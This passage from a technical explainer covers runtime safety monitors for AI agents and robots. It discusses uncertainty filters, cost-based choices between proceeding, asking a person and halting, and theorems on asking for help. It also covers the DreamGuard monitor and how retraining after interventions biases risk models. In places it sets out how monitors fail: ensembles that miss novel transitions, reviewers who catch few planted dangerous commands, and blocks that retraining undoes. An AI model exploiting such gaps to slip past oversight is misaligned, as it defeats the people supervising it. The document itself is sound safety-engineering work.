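The networks in UNISafe's ensemble can all make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal demonstrated this with a simulated car that entered a slippery zone, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's uncertainty score was no higher inside the zone than outside it and stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. The car's state and action were both familiar, so the ensemble could not detect in advance that the result would be new.

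Seo and colleagues had listed this among their method's limitations. The world model can mispredict even a familiar transition, and their ensemble is a separate module that may not reflect the world model's own uncertainty. They kept it separate because training several full world models takes a lot of computation and was less reliable in their tests. On the simulated car, an ensemble built into the world model kept 92.5% of runs safe, compared with 96.7% for the separate one.

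Cao and Bansal's alternative uses the error that the world model has just made. At each step, their filter measures the distance between the predicted *z* and the one it infers from the new camera images,

eₜ = ‖zₜ − ẑₜ‖.

The filter uses recent prediction errors to set a radius around the next prediction, much as Lin and colleagues' monitor sets its margin, and assumes the lowest safety value within that radius. In the slippery zone, the error rose sharply, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

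They also compared the filters on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, with 480 replayed runs in total. UNISafe and the new filter both rescued many runs in which the tomato was jerked out of the pan. When the filters received old camera images, the best earlier method rescued half as many runs as the new filter.

Like any score based on prediction errors, this one rises only after an error has occurred. Cao and Bansal limit the problem by starting each run with the widest radius that calibration allows, but they describe the method as reactive and do not claim it guarantees safety. An ensemble can flag an action before the agent takes it if the ensemble's networks disagree, so a builder has reason to use both signals.

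### Allowing for bad luck in familiar states

Even with a correct model, a filter can underestimate risk if it considers only the expected result of an action. UNISafe has this limitation, which two members of its team, Seo and Bajcsy, address with a later method in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026). They give the example of a robot arm sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same movement may serve the egg properly or flip it over, depending on how much oil is on the spatula, which the cameras cannot show.

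Seo and Bajcsy's method searches for the worst plausible result of each action and chooses an action that remains safe even then. A search over everything the world model can produce would find unrealistic disasters, and the filter would block nearly every action. Seo and Bajcsy therefore consider only results that are close to the world model's prediction, on a scale they calibrate from data, and that are not unfamiliar states.

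UNISafe treats an unfamiliar transition as a failure to be avoided, while the newer method excludes unfamiliar results from its worst case because the world model's predictions of them are unreliable. In tests on a real robot arm, the newer method reduced failures from 44% to 13%. A monitor whose interventions lead to new states would still need a separate check for unfamiliar transitions, because the actual result there may be worse than the worst plausible result the model predicts.

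## Deciding what to do once an unfamiliar state is reached

Even a good filter will sometimes let an agent into an unfamiliar state, where the monitor has to choose a response without a reliable risk estimate. It can let the agent proceed, allow only reversible actions, refer the decision to a person, hand control to a fallback policy, or halt the run. The right choice depends on the risk and on the drawbacks of each response.

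### Comparing the costs of proceeding, asking and halting

Suppose the migration team puts the cost of a harm at 100, the cost of halting a run at 5 and the cost of asking a person at 2. It expects the person to prevent 80% of harms. If the risk of continuing is *p*, the expected costs are

proceed: 100p

ask: 2 + 0.2 × 100p = 2 + 20p

halt: 5.

Proceeding has the lowest expected loss when *p* is below 2.5%, asking does between 2.5% and 15%, and halting does above 15%. The three risk estimates drawn from the detour's ten clean runs each lead to a different decision.

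| Estimate of the detour's risk | Proceed | Ask | Halt | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw frequency, 0% | 0 | 2.0 | 5 | Proceed |
| Add-one smoothing, 8.3% | 8.3 | 3.7 | 5 | Ask |
| 95% upper bound, 25.9% | 25.9 | 7.2 | 5 | Halt |

For a single decision, expected loss depends only on the average risk, even if that average is uncertain. If the team accepts the assumption behind smoothing, that every risk was equally likely at the outset, then it should use 8.3% and the monitor should ask. Acting on the upper bound instead raises the expected loss from 3.7 to 5 per run. The team would accept the extra 1.3 to guard against the assumption being too favourable.

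The risk estimate based on the ten runs may well be too favourable, because none of them reached the detour after a block. If the team treats those records as irrelevant, smoothing gives a risk of 50%, and halting has the lowest expected loss.

### When halting does harm

Halting does little harm before a migration starts. Halfway through, customers may be locked out of both databases, and the expected loss from halting might be 40 instead of 5. Asking, with an expected loss of at most 22, is then the best response to any risk above 2.5%. If nobody is available to ask, the agent should proceed unless the risk is above 40%. The detour's risk is at most 25.9%, so proceeding has a lower expected loss than halting.

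A self-driving car has the same problem. Stopping in a car park does almost no harm, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway may cause the crash the car was trying to avoid.

A builder therefore needs a separate estimate for each state of how much harm stopping there would do. The builder can also create safe stopping points. For example, the migration agent could work in batches and leave the old database usable after each one. The monitor should then make its cautious decisions at those points, before stopping becomes more harmful.

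Even a harmless halt leaves the task undone. At its strictest setting, ProbGuard reduced completed household tasks from 59% to 10%.

### Allowing only reversible actions

If the agent can undo a mistake, it can try an unfamiliar action without risking much. Suppose making a backup adds a loss of 1 but cuts the loss caused by a harm from 100 to 10. The expected loss from proceeding is then 1 + 10*p*, where *p* is the probability of harm. This is always less than the loss from asking, and it is less than the loss from halting when *p* is below 40%.

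The calculation assumes that someone notices the harm while the backup still exists. If the team discovers only half of corrupted migrations in time, the average harm is 55, and proceeding with a backup is the best of these options only when the risk is between 2.2% and 2.9%. A backup is therefore worth much less if nobody checks for corruption.

Some actions only look reversible. An agent can delete a file it has shared, but anyone who has read the file will still know what was in it. A monitor that allows only reversible actions needs a list of them, and an error in that list can do as much harm as an error in the risk estimate.

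An agent can also learn to avoid states it cannot get out of. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot arm that has pushed an object off the table. The paper's algorithm learns to detect and avoid such states and calls for help if the agent enters one. In simulated control tasks, it needed less experience and fewer interventions than earlier methods. The agent did not know the irreversible states in advance, so this approach is better suited to a robot that may drop a toy than to an agent that may email customer records to a stranger.

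### Handing over to a fallback policy

A fallback policy can act faster than a person, so it is the natural choice for a car or a robot arm. Suppose a fallback has a loss of 3 from delay and a well-supported risk of 1%. Its expected loss is 3 + 1 = 4, so it replaces halting as the best response to high risks, and asking a person is best only for risks between 2.5% and 10%.

An estimate of the fallback's risk needs as much evidence as an estimate of the agent's. If the only evidence is ten clean runs, the smoothed estimate of the fallback's risk is 8.3% and its cost is 11.3, more than twice the cost of halting. The migration detour is a fallback of this kind.

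A fallback can also fail because it has little experience of the states in which it takes over, so UNISafe stops and calls a person when the fallback's own action is unfamiliar.

### The case for pessimism

Calculating expected harm requires a list of possible harms and a probability for each, but pessimism can protect against harms that nobody thought to list. Cohen and Hutter (2020) prove this in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* for an idealised agent with a mentor, which may be a person or a policy known to be safe.

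The agent considers many possible models of the world and updates the probability of each as it gathers observations. At each step, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case value among them:

policy = argmax over π of [ min over the chosen models ν of V(π, ν) ].

A higher β makes the agent consider less probable models, so it becomes more pessimistic. The agent lets the mentor act when a random draw from its beliefs suggests that the mentor would do sufficiently better, or when every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

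Take any event *E* that has never happened, such as an agent wiping a company's backups. Cohen and Hutter prove that

P(the agent, rather than the mentor, ever causes E for the first time) ≤ (1 − β) / w,

where *w* is the initial probability of a particular "doomed" model. This model matches the real world until *E* happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until *E* happens, every observation fits the doomed model as well as the true one, so no amount of experience can rule it out. If β is high enough, the agent always considers the doomed model and so gives *E* a worst-case value of zero. It will then choose something else or let the mentor act.

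The theorem's main attraction is that the designers do not have to describe *E* or even think of it. But the necessary pessimism can be extreme. If *w* is 0.1%, limiting the probability to 5% requires a β of 99.995%. With a β of 99.9%, the limit is 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

The theorem assumes that the true model is among those the agent considers, and that checking whether *E* has happened takes limited computation. In general, nobody can compute this agent's beliefs in practice. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that its probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. They give no limit on how many requests this takes.

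If the agent takes the detour after a monitor blocks it, that is itself an event that has never happened before. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave the first such detour to a person. It would also leave the first use of a new and better migration method to a person, because the proof applies to good events as well as bad ones.

### How often a cautious agent has to ask

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study how much help an agent needs. They multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, so small risks compound over many steps. They prove that, in general, an agent that asks for help on an ever smaller share of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would.

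Their proof divides the possible states into sections, and an answer about one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other has an average risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 times learns about at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. It makes about 450,000 mistakes, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly

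e^(−450,000 / 40,000) = e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

The agent can do much better if the mentor follows a policy from a known set that is simple enough to learn. Plaut, Zhu and Russell's algorithm mostly follows what it has learned so far. It asks the mentor for help when it has not seen the mentor choose its intended action in a sufficiently similar state. As the number of steps grows, both the added probability of catastrophe and the share of steps that need help approach zero.

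This result relies on an assumption called local generalisation. If π(*x*) is the mentor's action in state *x* and μ(*x*, *a*) is the chance that action *a* avoids catastrophe there, then

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′).

Advice about one state is nearly as good in a similar state. The agent's safety guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so it provides little assurance of safety if the mentor is unsafe.

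*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions can have permanent effects. It compares the agent's total reward with the mentor's when both start from the same state and each follows its own path. An agent that does permanent damage early therefore falls behind on every later step, even if it acts as well as possible afterward. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall per step and its rate of asking for help both approach zero over time.

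The rates are less encouraging because the bounds shrink more slowly as *n*, the number of measurements that describe a state, increases. Ignoring constant factors, the share of *T* steps that need help is at most about T^(−1/(4n+2)) in the 2024 result and T^(−1/(2n+2)) in the 2025 one. The table shows how these rates depend on *n*.

| Measurements per state | Share of a million steps, 2024 result | Share of a million steps, 2025 result | Steps until the 2025 share is 1% |
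|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 3 | 37% | 18% | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 72% | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 97% | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

These are worst-case rates, and a real agent may need much less help. But describing the state of a language-model agent takes far more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the rate barely falls when *n* is large, and suggest that starting with existing records could improve it considerably. The builder of a monitor has such records, but they mostly cover states from before any intervention, so the agent would still have to ask for help in the states that interventions create.

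The algorithm also has to measure the distance between states perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar states. The best monitor in the MOOD tests caught only about 39% of unfamiliar failures.

### The case for entering some unfamiliar states

A monitor that always halts in unfamiliar states never learns which were safe. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has no mentor and can either act or abstain. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0 and provides no information. Acting gives a reward of at most 1, but the possible loss is unlimited. Similar situations have similar results.

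Liaw and Plaut prove that some caution is necessary. If extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts on its first step can have an infinite expected loss. They also prove that caution has a limit. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 situations, all at a distance of 1,000 from anything familiar. Its knowledge may be consistent with two worlds, one in which acting always earns 1 and one in which acting loses 999. It may give up 1,000 in total if it never acts, but it may lose 999 by acting once to find out. Because it has no safe way to learn which world it is in, they conclude that it should abstain every time.

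An agent can start by acting only in situations close to familiar ones. One algorithm does this by keeping to a trusted region around familiar situations, and it stops acting in parts of that region where the results show harm. If the situations keep coming from one fixed distribution, its average loss compared with the best possible choices falls to zero. The migration team could similarly try the detour first on small databases that closely resemble those in its records. But the algorithm assumes that abstaining is always safe, which is false for a car on a motorway or a half-finished migration.

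The opposite of pessimism is to assume that anything unknown is excellent. The R-max algorithm (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) starts by assuming that every action in every state earns the highest possible reward. The agent follows the best plan under this assumption. Once it has tried an action in a state often enough, it replaces the assumption for that action and state with what it observed. Each plan therefore either earns nearly the best possible reward or has a good chance of leading the agent to something it has yet to learn.

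Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that, with high probability, R-max comes close to the best achievable average reward. The number of steps it needs grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions, the time a good policy takes to approach its long-run average reward, and the precision required. But the proof requires about 47 million trials of each action in each state even for a problem with three states, rewards from 0 to 1, an error setting of 0.1, and a good policy that approaches its long-run average in three steps.

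R-max suits only settings where the agent can recover from its mistakes. Brafman and Tennenholtz consider their results interesting mainly where every state is reachable from every other. They score a policy by its value from the worst starting state. If the agent earns nothing in one state and cannot leave it, every policy scores zero, so any agent would meet R-max's guarantee, even one that destroys a database on its first attempt.

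If the team can tolerate a few failures, however, the benefits of learning can quickly outweigh the harm. Suppose the detour has a two-thirds chance of being harmless and a one-third chance of carrying a 25% risk, which again averages 8.3%. The monitor must handle 190 blocked runs, with the same costs as before.

| Approach | Expected cost of 190 runs |
|---|---|
| Halt every run | 950 |
| Ask about every run | 697 |
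| Let ten runs proceed, then decide | 451 |
| Ask about ten runs, then decide | 404 |

In the last two rows, the monitor lets the remaining 180 runs proceed if the first ten show no harm, and halts them otherwise. The figure of 404 assumes that the team learns of the harms a person prevents as well as those that happen. Asking first provides the same information here as other ways of learning, with fewer harms.

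Halting all 190 runs becomes the better choice if harm is bad enough. If each harm counted as a loss of 10,000, the expected loss would be about 8,300 from the ten unchecked runs alone, and about 1,700 even from ten checked runs. The loss from halting all 190 would still be 950.

### DreamGuard, a monitor that can hold an action

Most monitors for language-model agents only allow or block an action. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a third response, "hold", for cases where confidence is low or risk has built up over several steps. It stops the action before the agent carries it out, which leaves time for a cautious response such as asking a person.

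DreamGuard turns the instruction, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. A small recurrent network combines these with a summary of the run so far and predicts the state that would follow. From that prediction, the monitor calculates two scores. One estimates the risk that the action is itself harmful, and the other estimates whether the run is heading for harm within about three steps. The monitor smooths the second score over time in two ways and combines all the evidence into a single risk score with the formula

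S = 1 − (1 − w₁p₁)(1 − w₂p₂)(1 − w₃p₃),

where the *p*s are the immediate risk and the two smoothed scores, and the *w*s are weights. With weights of 1 and scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, *S* is 0.79. The monitor blocks the action if the immediate risk is above one threshold, and holds it if *S* is above another.

Holding is meant for cases of low confidence, but DreamGuard has no separate measure of how unfamiliar a state is. If the network wrongly gives an unfamiliar action a low risk score, the action goes ahead. A builder who wants to hold unfamiliar actions would have to add a detector for them.

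Lin, Yu and colleagues trained the monitor and set its thresholds on runs from *SafetyDrift*, then used the same thresholds on three other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs held or blocked | Safe runs held or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift, new runs | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

False alarms were eight times as common on AgentDojo as on the runs most like the training data. Warnings also came later on unfamiliar tasks. DreamGuard intervened before the first harmful step in 96.3% of unsafe *SafetyDrift* runs but in only 34.8% of unsafe ASSE-Security runs. In the remaining unsafe runs, it acted at the harmful step, later, or not at all.

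The team also tested DreamGuard with a live agent based on GPT-5.1, on 48 unsafe tasks and 52 harmless ones. The safety rate on unsafe tasks rose from 18.75% without a monitor to 72.92%, while success on harmless tasks fell from 94.23% to 90.38%, a difference of two tasks. This trade-off is good if harm is much worse than an unfinished task. However, DreamGuard's procedure ends at the first hold or block, so the test did not measure what a reviewer would decide after a hold or what the agent would do next.

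### The load on human reviewers

False alarms determine how much work a reviewer has. Suppose a company makes 1,000 runs a day, ten of them unsafe. At DreamGuard's *SafetyDrift* rates, the monitor would stop about 46 runs, and about one in five of those would be unsafe. At its AgentDojo rates, it would stop about 299, and eight of those would be unsafe. If each review takes five minutes, reviewers would need about four hours a day at the *SafetyDrift* rates and about 25 at the AgentDojo rates.

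Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start to approve everything. The cost calculation assumed that a person prevents 80% of harms, but Anthropic's paid testers caught only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. At that rate, the cost of asking is 2 + 86.4*p*, so asking is never the lowest-cost response. The best response is to proceed if the risk is below 5% and halt if it is above.

More generally, asking is worthwhile at some level of risk only if

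share of harms prevented > cost of asking / cost of halting.

With penalties of 2 and 5, the reviewer has to prevent more than 40% of harms. A builder can measure the share the reviewer prevents by planting known dangerous actions among the requests. Reviewers may do better than Anthropic's testers if they see fewer requests and the monitor explains why it stopped each one.

For an unfamiliar and irreversible step, it is safer for the monitor to ask a person what they would do than whether the agent may proceed. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions that they would never have taken themselves. In the theorems on asking for help, the mentor chooses the action, but most permission prompts only let the person approve or reject the agent's choice.

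A request also needs a time limit. If nobody answers before it expires, the monitor should do whatever it would have done with no person available, and should not treat silence as approval.

### Choosing a response in advance

A monitor has little time during a run to weigh the downsides of each response, so the team should choose the responses beforehand. The table gives initial choices for unfamiliar states where the risk estimate is too poor to determine the response. A fallback counts as good only if its records include states like the one in which it would take over.

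| Can the team undo the action? | Is there time to ask? | Is the fallback good? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes or no | Proceed with a backup, and have a person check the first few results |
| Yes | No | Yes or no | Proceed with a backup and an automatic check for harm |
| No | Yes | Yes | Ask a person, and hand over to the fallback if nobody answers |
| No | Yes | No | Ask a person to choose the action, and halt if nobody answers and stopping is safe |
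| No | No | Yes | Hand over to the fallback |
| No | No | No | Halt if stopping is safe, and otherwise take the least risky route to a state where it is |

An agent has time to ask a person only if it can wait safely for the answer, even when someone is on duty. A database migration agent that has changed nothing can wait overnight. If it has already locked customers out of the old database, it may have only minutes, so the team should have tested a way to restore access before the run began.

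## Updating the risk model after the monitor is switched on

Once a monitor is on, every run adds to the records, including runs that reach unfamiliar states because of the monitor's interventions. The team can use these records to correct the risk model. But the records contain no outcomes for the actions the monitor blocked, and retraining without allowing for this can make the monitor worse.

### What the new records contain and what they lack

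In the migration example, a fifth of monitored runs take the detour. After 59 detours without harm, the 95% upper bound on the detour's risk falls below 5%. Reaching 59 detours takes about 295 monitored runs, or about 310 if the team counts only detours caused by a block.

The records of the direct route stop at 38 harms in 190 runs. If a new version of the database software cut that route's risk to 5%, the monitor would keep blocking it, because there would be no new runs to show the improvement.

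An estimate that is too low tends to correct itself, because the monitor allows the action and the harms soon appear in the records, but an estimate that is too high can persist because the monitor blocks the action. For example, if a route has a true risk of 5%, there is a 9% chance that at least two of ten recorded runs ended in harm. A monitor that uses raw frequencies then blocks the route, so there are no later runs to correct the estimate. After several updates, the remaining errors will mostly be overestimates for blocked actions.

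### How retraining can undo a monitor's work

Suppose the detour has a 2% risk of harm. After 1,000 monitored runs, the team retrains the risk model to predict harm from the route the agent proposed. The agent proposed the direct route 190 times, and about four of those runs ended in harm, so the new model estimates the direct route's risk at 2%. The monitor then allows the direct route, and a fifth of the runs that take it again end in harm. The next retraining restores the 20% estimate and the block. The overall risk alternates between 1.2% with the block and 4.6% without it.

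*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) describes the same mistake in medicine. A risk score shows that a drug raises the risk of emergency admission, so doctors take patients off it. If analysts then fit a new score to the patients' original prescriptions and their later admissions, the drug looks safer than it is.

They write repeated retraining as

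ρₑ = h(ρₑ₋₁),

where ρₑ is the estimate after round *e* and *h* gives the risk that results from acting on the previous estimate. A higher estimate leads to a stronger intervention and so to less harm, which means *h* slopes downwards. It therefore has exactly one fixed point, an estimate that retraining leaves unchanged. If the slope there is −1 or steeper, the estimates end up alternating between two values, unless they start exactly at the fixed point. If interventions respond weakly enough to the estimate, the estimates converge.

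Suppose that, instead of blocking the direct route, the monitor sends some of these runs to a reviewer who prevents every harm in the runs they check. If the share it sends is four times the estimated risk, the next estimate is

20% × (1 − 4ρ).

Successive estimates are 20%, 4%, 16.8% and 6.6%, and they slowly settle at 11.1%. If the share is instead six times the estimated risk, up to a maximum of 100%, the estimates alternate between 20% and 0% forever.

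The 11.1% is accurate as long as the reviewers keep working at that rate, but it is far too low for an agent that nobody checks. Liley and colleagues also show that harm is not generally minimised when the model's estimates settle down, and that a better-fitting method can appear to perform worse once interventions have changed the data. A team that looked only at observed accuracy might therefore reject a real improvement.

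### Performative prediction

**Performative prediction** is prediction that changes the outcomes it is meant to predict. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term to machine learning in 2020, and the survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the field back to economic work of the 1950s. A 2026 survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, gives the example of schools that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and then help them. If the help works, the predictions turn out wrong.

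Let *D*(θ) be the distribution of data after a team deploys a model with parameters θ, and let Loss(θ, *D*) be the model's average error on data from *D*. A model θₛ is *stable* if it is the best model for the data it produces:

θₛ = argmin over θ of Loss(θ, D(θₛ)).

A model θₒ is *optimal* if no other model has a lower error on its own data:

θₒ = argmin over θ of Loss(θ, D(θ)).

Repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the loss is well behaved and the data change smoothly with the model. A monitor with a threshold breaks the second condition, because a tiny change in the estimate can turn a block into an approval. In the migration example, no single risk estimate for a proposed direct route is stable, because an estimate above 10% leads to a risk of 2% and any other estimate leads to a risk of 20%.

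Both definitions are also about predicting accurately, while the team wants less harm. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that predictions can always be accurate in a statistical sense, however they affect the outcomes, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. The 11.1% estimate is an example if the team could have reviewed every direct migration.

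Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real-world dataset that shows how outcomes change as a team deploys different models, so experiments in this field use invented or partly invented data. The field therefore helps teams recognise the problem more than it helps them choose a tested procedure. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) suggests that practitioners judge how serious the problem is by rating how strongly a model changes its environment and how severe those changes are. By those ratings, a monitor that redirects a fifth of all database migrations needs much more care than one that redirects one in a thousand harmless searches.

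### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A risk model can appear to improve after deployment because the interventions it prompts do harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) gives a hypothetical example from cancer care. A hospital wants to give fewer dying patients radiotherapy, so it predicts survival from how fast each tumour grows and treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The patients who would have benefited therefore lose the treatment and die sooner, as the model predicted.

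The paper uses the **AUC** to measure how well a model separates the two outcomes. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, counting ties as half. The paper calls a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. The results apply when there are two groups of patients whose sizes do not change, and doctors treated either everyone or no one before deployment but treat only one group afterwards.

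A monitor that starts to intervene in high-risk runs fits the case where nobody received treatment before. Under these conditions, a rise in AUC means the interventions do harm, and a fall means they help. The table shows this for the migration example, excluding the few runs in which the agent chooses the detour unprompted.

| Risk after a block | Harms in 190 blocked runs | AUC | Effect of the monitor |
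|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor off (20% on the direct route) | 38 | 0.83 | – |
| 2% | 4 | 0.57 | Much less harm |
| 15% | 29 | 0.81 | Slightly less harm |
| 30% | 57 | 0.87 | More harm |

A team that judged the monitor by its AUC would keep the version that increases harm and withdraw the best one.

Calibration, the match between predicted and observed risks, can mislead in the same way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, deploying it either left decisions unchanged or changed them only where treatment makes no difference. If the model predicts that 20% of migrations will end in harm, and 20% still do after the monitor redirects them, the model's estimate looks perfect even though the redirection did not reduce the rate of harm.

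Their simulations varied the sizes of the groups, the effect of treatment and how much that effect differed between groups. They produced harmful models with a rising AUC at ordinary treatment effects and without large differences between the groups. The AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. The simulations do not show how common such models are in hospitals.

The sign of the change cannot replace a direct count of harms. The sign reverses if the old policy was to intervene in every run, and the rule may fail if the mix of runs changes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to a random subset of caregivers. A software team can randomize by customer or machine instead.

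### Separating the risk with and without an intervention

The first remedy is to record what the monitor did and estimate two risks for each proposed action. Let *r*₀ be the risk if the action goes ahead, *r*₁ the risk if the monitor intervenes, and *b* the share of cases in which it intervenes. The observed risk is then

r = (1 − b) · r₀ + b · r₁.

Mishler and Dalmasso (2022) use a formula of this kind in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* to show why predictions go wrong when decisions change. For the direct route, *b* rises from 0 to 1 and the observed risk falls from 20% to 2%, although neither *r*₀ nor *r*₁ has changed. They recommend predicting the outcome without an intervention, which under reasonable conditions also removes the need to keep retraining. A monitor needs *r*₁ as well, because blocking makes sense only if it lowers the risk.

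For each decision, the log should contain the state, the proposed action, the risk estimate, the model version, the monitor's response, the agent's next action and the final outcome. The team also has to keep the old unmonitored runs, because they are the only evidence about *r*₀ if the monitor always blocks the direct route.

The two risks are harder to separate when a person decides which actions go ahead. Suppose a reviewer looks at the 190 direct migrations and approves the 100 that have a recent backup. Five of those end in harm. If the log does not include backup status, the direct route appears to have a risk of 5%. The 90 rejected migrations would have caused the other 33 harms, a risk of 37%. The team needs a record of everything that affected both the reviewer's decision and the outcome.

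Another option is to keep the old model and add a new one. Liley and colleagues analyse a strategy in which each new score estimates the risk that remains after the interventions based on earlier scores. In the migration example, the monitor would still use the old model to decide whether to block the direct route, and would use a new one, trained on redirected runs, to decide whether the detour is safe enough. Each model is then used in the setting its training data came from. The drawback is that each update adds more interventions, and their total burden has no limit.

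### Letting a few blocked actions through

The monitor can also allow a small random share of the actions it would otherwise block, so that the team can keep observing their outcomes. If it allows 5% of the 190 direct migrations in every 1,000 runs, the team gets about 9.5 observations. At a 20% risk, about 1.9 of those migrations end in harm, compared with about 0.2 if the agent had taken a detour with a 2% risk each time.

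Suppose the agent proposes the direct route in 190 runs. The monitor lets ten go ahead, and two of them end in harm. It redirects the other 180, and four of those end in harm. A model trained only on which route the agent proposed, and not on whether the monitor blocked it, would give the direct route a risk of 6/190, or 3.2%, and the monitor would stop blocking it. Estimating the two cases separately gives a risk of 20% when the direct route goes ahead and 2.2% when it is blocked, so the monitor keeps blocking it.

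The team can also use releases to learn when a block is no longer necessary, but this is slow. If the direct route has become safe, the team needs 29 released runs without harm to bring the upper bound on its harm rate below 10%. That takes about 3,050 runs in total at a 5% release rate and about 760 at 20%. If the route were still as dangerous as before, the 20% rate would cause 7.6 harms per 1,000 runs.

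Engineers have to choose at random which blocked migrations to release. If they release only the ones they consider safe, the results have the same bias as the reviewer's approvals. The log should also include the probability of release, so that engineers can use importance weights to make the released runs represent those that stayed blocked. At a release rate of 5%, each released run counts 20 times.

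Liley and colleagues propose a closely related remedy for medicine, a random **hold-out set** of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. These patients' outcomes give an unbiased estimate of the risk without score-guided care, but the patients lose any benefit of the score, which raises an ethical problem. For a monitor, holding out a whole run measures something slightly different from releasing one action, because the monitor can still prevent a later harm after it releases one action, but it never intervenes in a held-out run.

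The team should set the release rate to zero for actions whose harm it cannot tolerate, such as emailing customer records to strangers, and accept that live runs will never correct the model's risk estimates for those actions.

### Collecting data in simulation

In a simulation, the monitor can let through every action it would normally block without hurting anyone. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that simple repeated retraining works well when a team can simulate how the environment responds to each new model. Letting a few of these actions through in live use can show whether the simulated risks are about right.

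A team need not wait for simulated runs to reach rare states by chance. Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-GIL*, collect demonstrations while deliberately pushing the expert towards danger. At each step, the robot carries out

expert's action + disturbance,

where the disturbance is the error that would bring the robot closest to failure. The records pair the state with the expert's own action, so they show how to recover.

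In a simulation of a wheeled robot steering around obstacles, the trained policy collided in 19% of runs when the disturbance could reach 20% of the maximum turning rate, and in 7% when it could reach 60%. Random disturbances did not improve safety. The safe runs scored about 6% worse on the expert's measure. Ciftci and colleagues warn that beyond some point even the expert fails to recover.

The migration team could similarly start simulated runs just after a block, with a half-copied database. These runs would help estimate the risk in each state, but not how often agents reach it, because the team would have chosen the starting points.

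### Learning from expert corrections

DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, collects training data in the states that a learned policy reaches. The robot acts, an expert supplies the right action for each state it visits, and the team retrains the policy with these examples added to the data. The retrained robot reaches new states, so the process repeats. Unlike the varied demonstrations that helped the robot arms go round obstacles, these examples do not require anyone to guess where the robot will go.

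In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) retrain both the robot's policy and the monitor after each round, using all the data so far. In the first round, a person watches every run and takes over when something looks wrong. The system labels the states just before each takeover as failures and trains a classifier to recognise them. In later rounds, the monitor simulates 200 possible futures, each ten steps long, and calls the person if the futures look unfamiliar or if at least five of the last ten states look like failures.

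Under these labels, a harm that the person prevents still counts as a failure, which avoids the mistake of naive retraining. The table shows how often the robot and the person together completed each task in the third round. ThriftyDAgger, an earlier method, calls for help when a state looks new or risky. Both methods used a similar number of interventions.

| Task | Liu, Dass and colleagues | ThriftyDAgger |
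|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 100% | 88.1% |
| Threading (simulated) | 98.7% | 77.5% |
| Packing coffee pods (real) | 92.5% | 57.5% |
| Gear assembly (real) | 82.9% | 70.0% |

The labels record one person's judgement per task rather than actual harm. If that person takes over needlessly, the takeover is still labelled a failure, and nobody finds out that the robot would have succeeded. After the first round, the person watches only when the monitor alerts them, so a danger the monitor misses produces no label. In a separate test with constant human supervision, the steps the monitor flagged and the steps where the person saw a failure overlapped by only 21% to 32%, though this was better than any earlier method tested.

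A team could make this worse by treating the monitor's own blocks as failures, because each false alarm would then make the next one more likely.

Later systems require less human effort. *ARMADA* (2025) runs several robots in parallel and calls a person only when it detects a failure, with nearly 95% detection accuracy. Over several rounds, its success rate rose more than four times as much as that of earlier methods, and its need for help fell more than twice as much.

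Retraining the agent can also invalidate the monitor. Many monitors use the policy's own uncertainty, so their thresholds need recalibrating whenever the policy changes. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) avoids this by using a separate model that estimates from camera images how much of the task is done. The system calls a person if progress drops sharply or stalls. The same rule stayed in place through three rounds of retraining. On each of four simulated tasks, its best setting had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on failed and on successful runs) of at least 96%.

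However, progress is a poor measure of many harms. An agent can make progress on its task while emailing a confidential summary to the wrong person. A monitor for such harms still needs a risk model, and the monitor's old records are out of date once the agent changes.

### Noticing that the risk model has become less accurate

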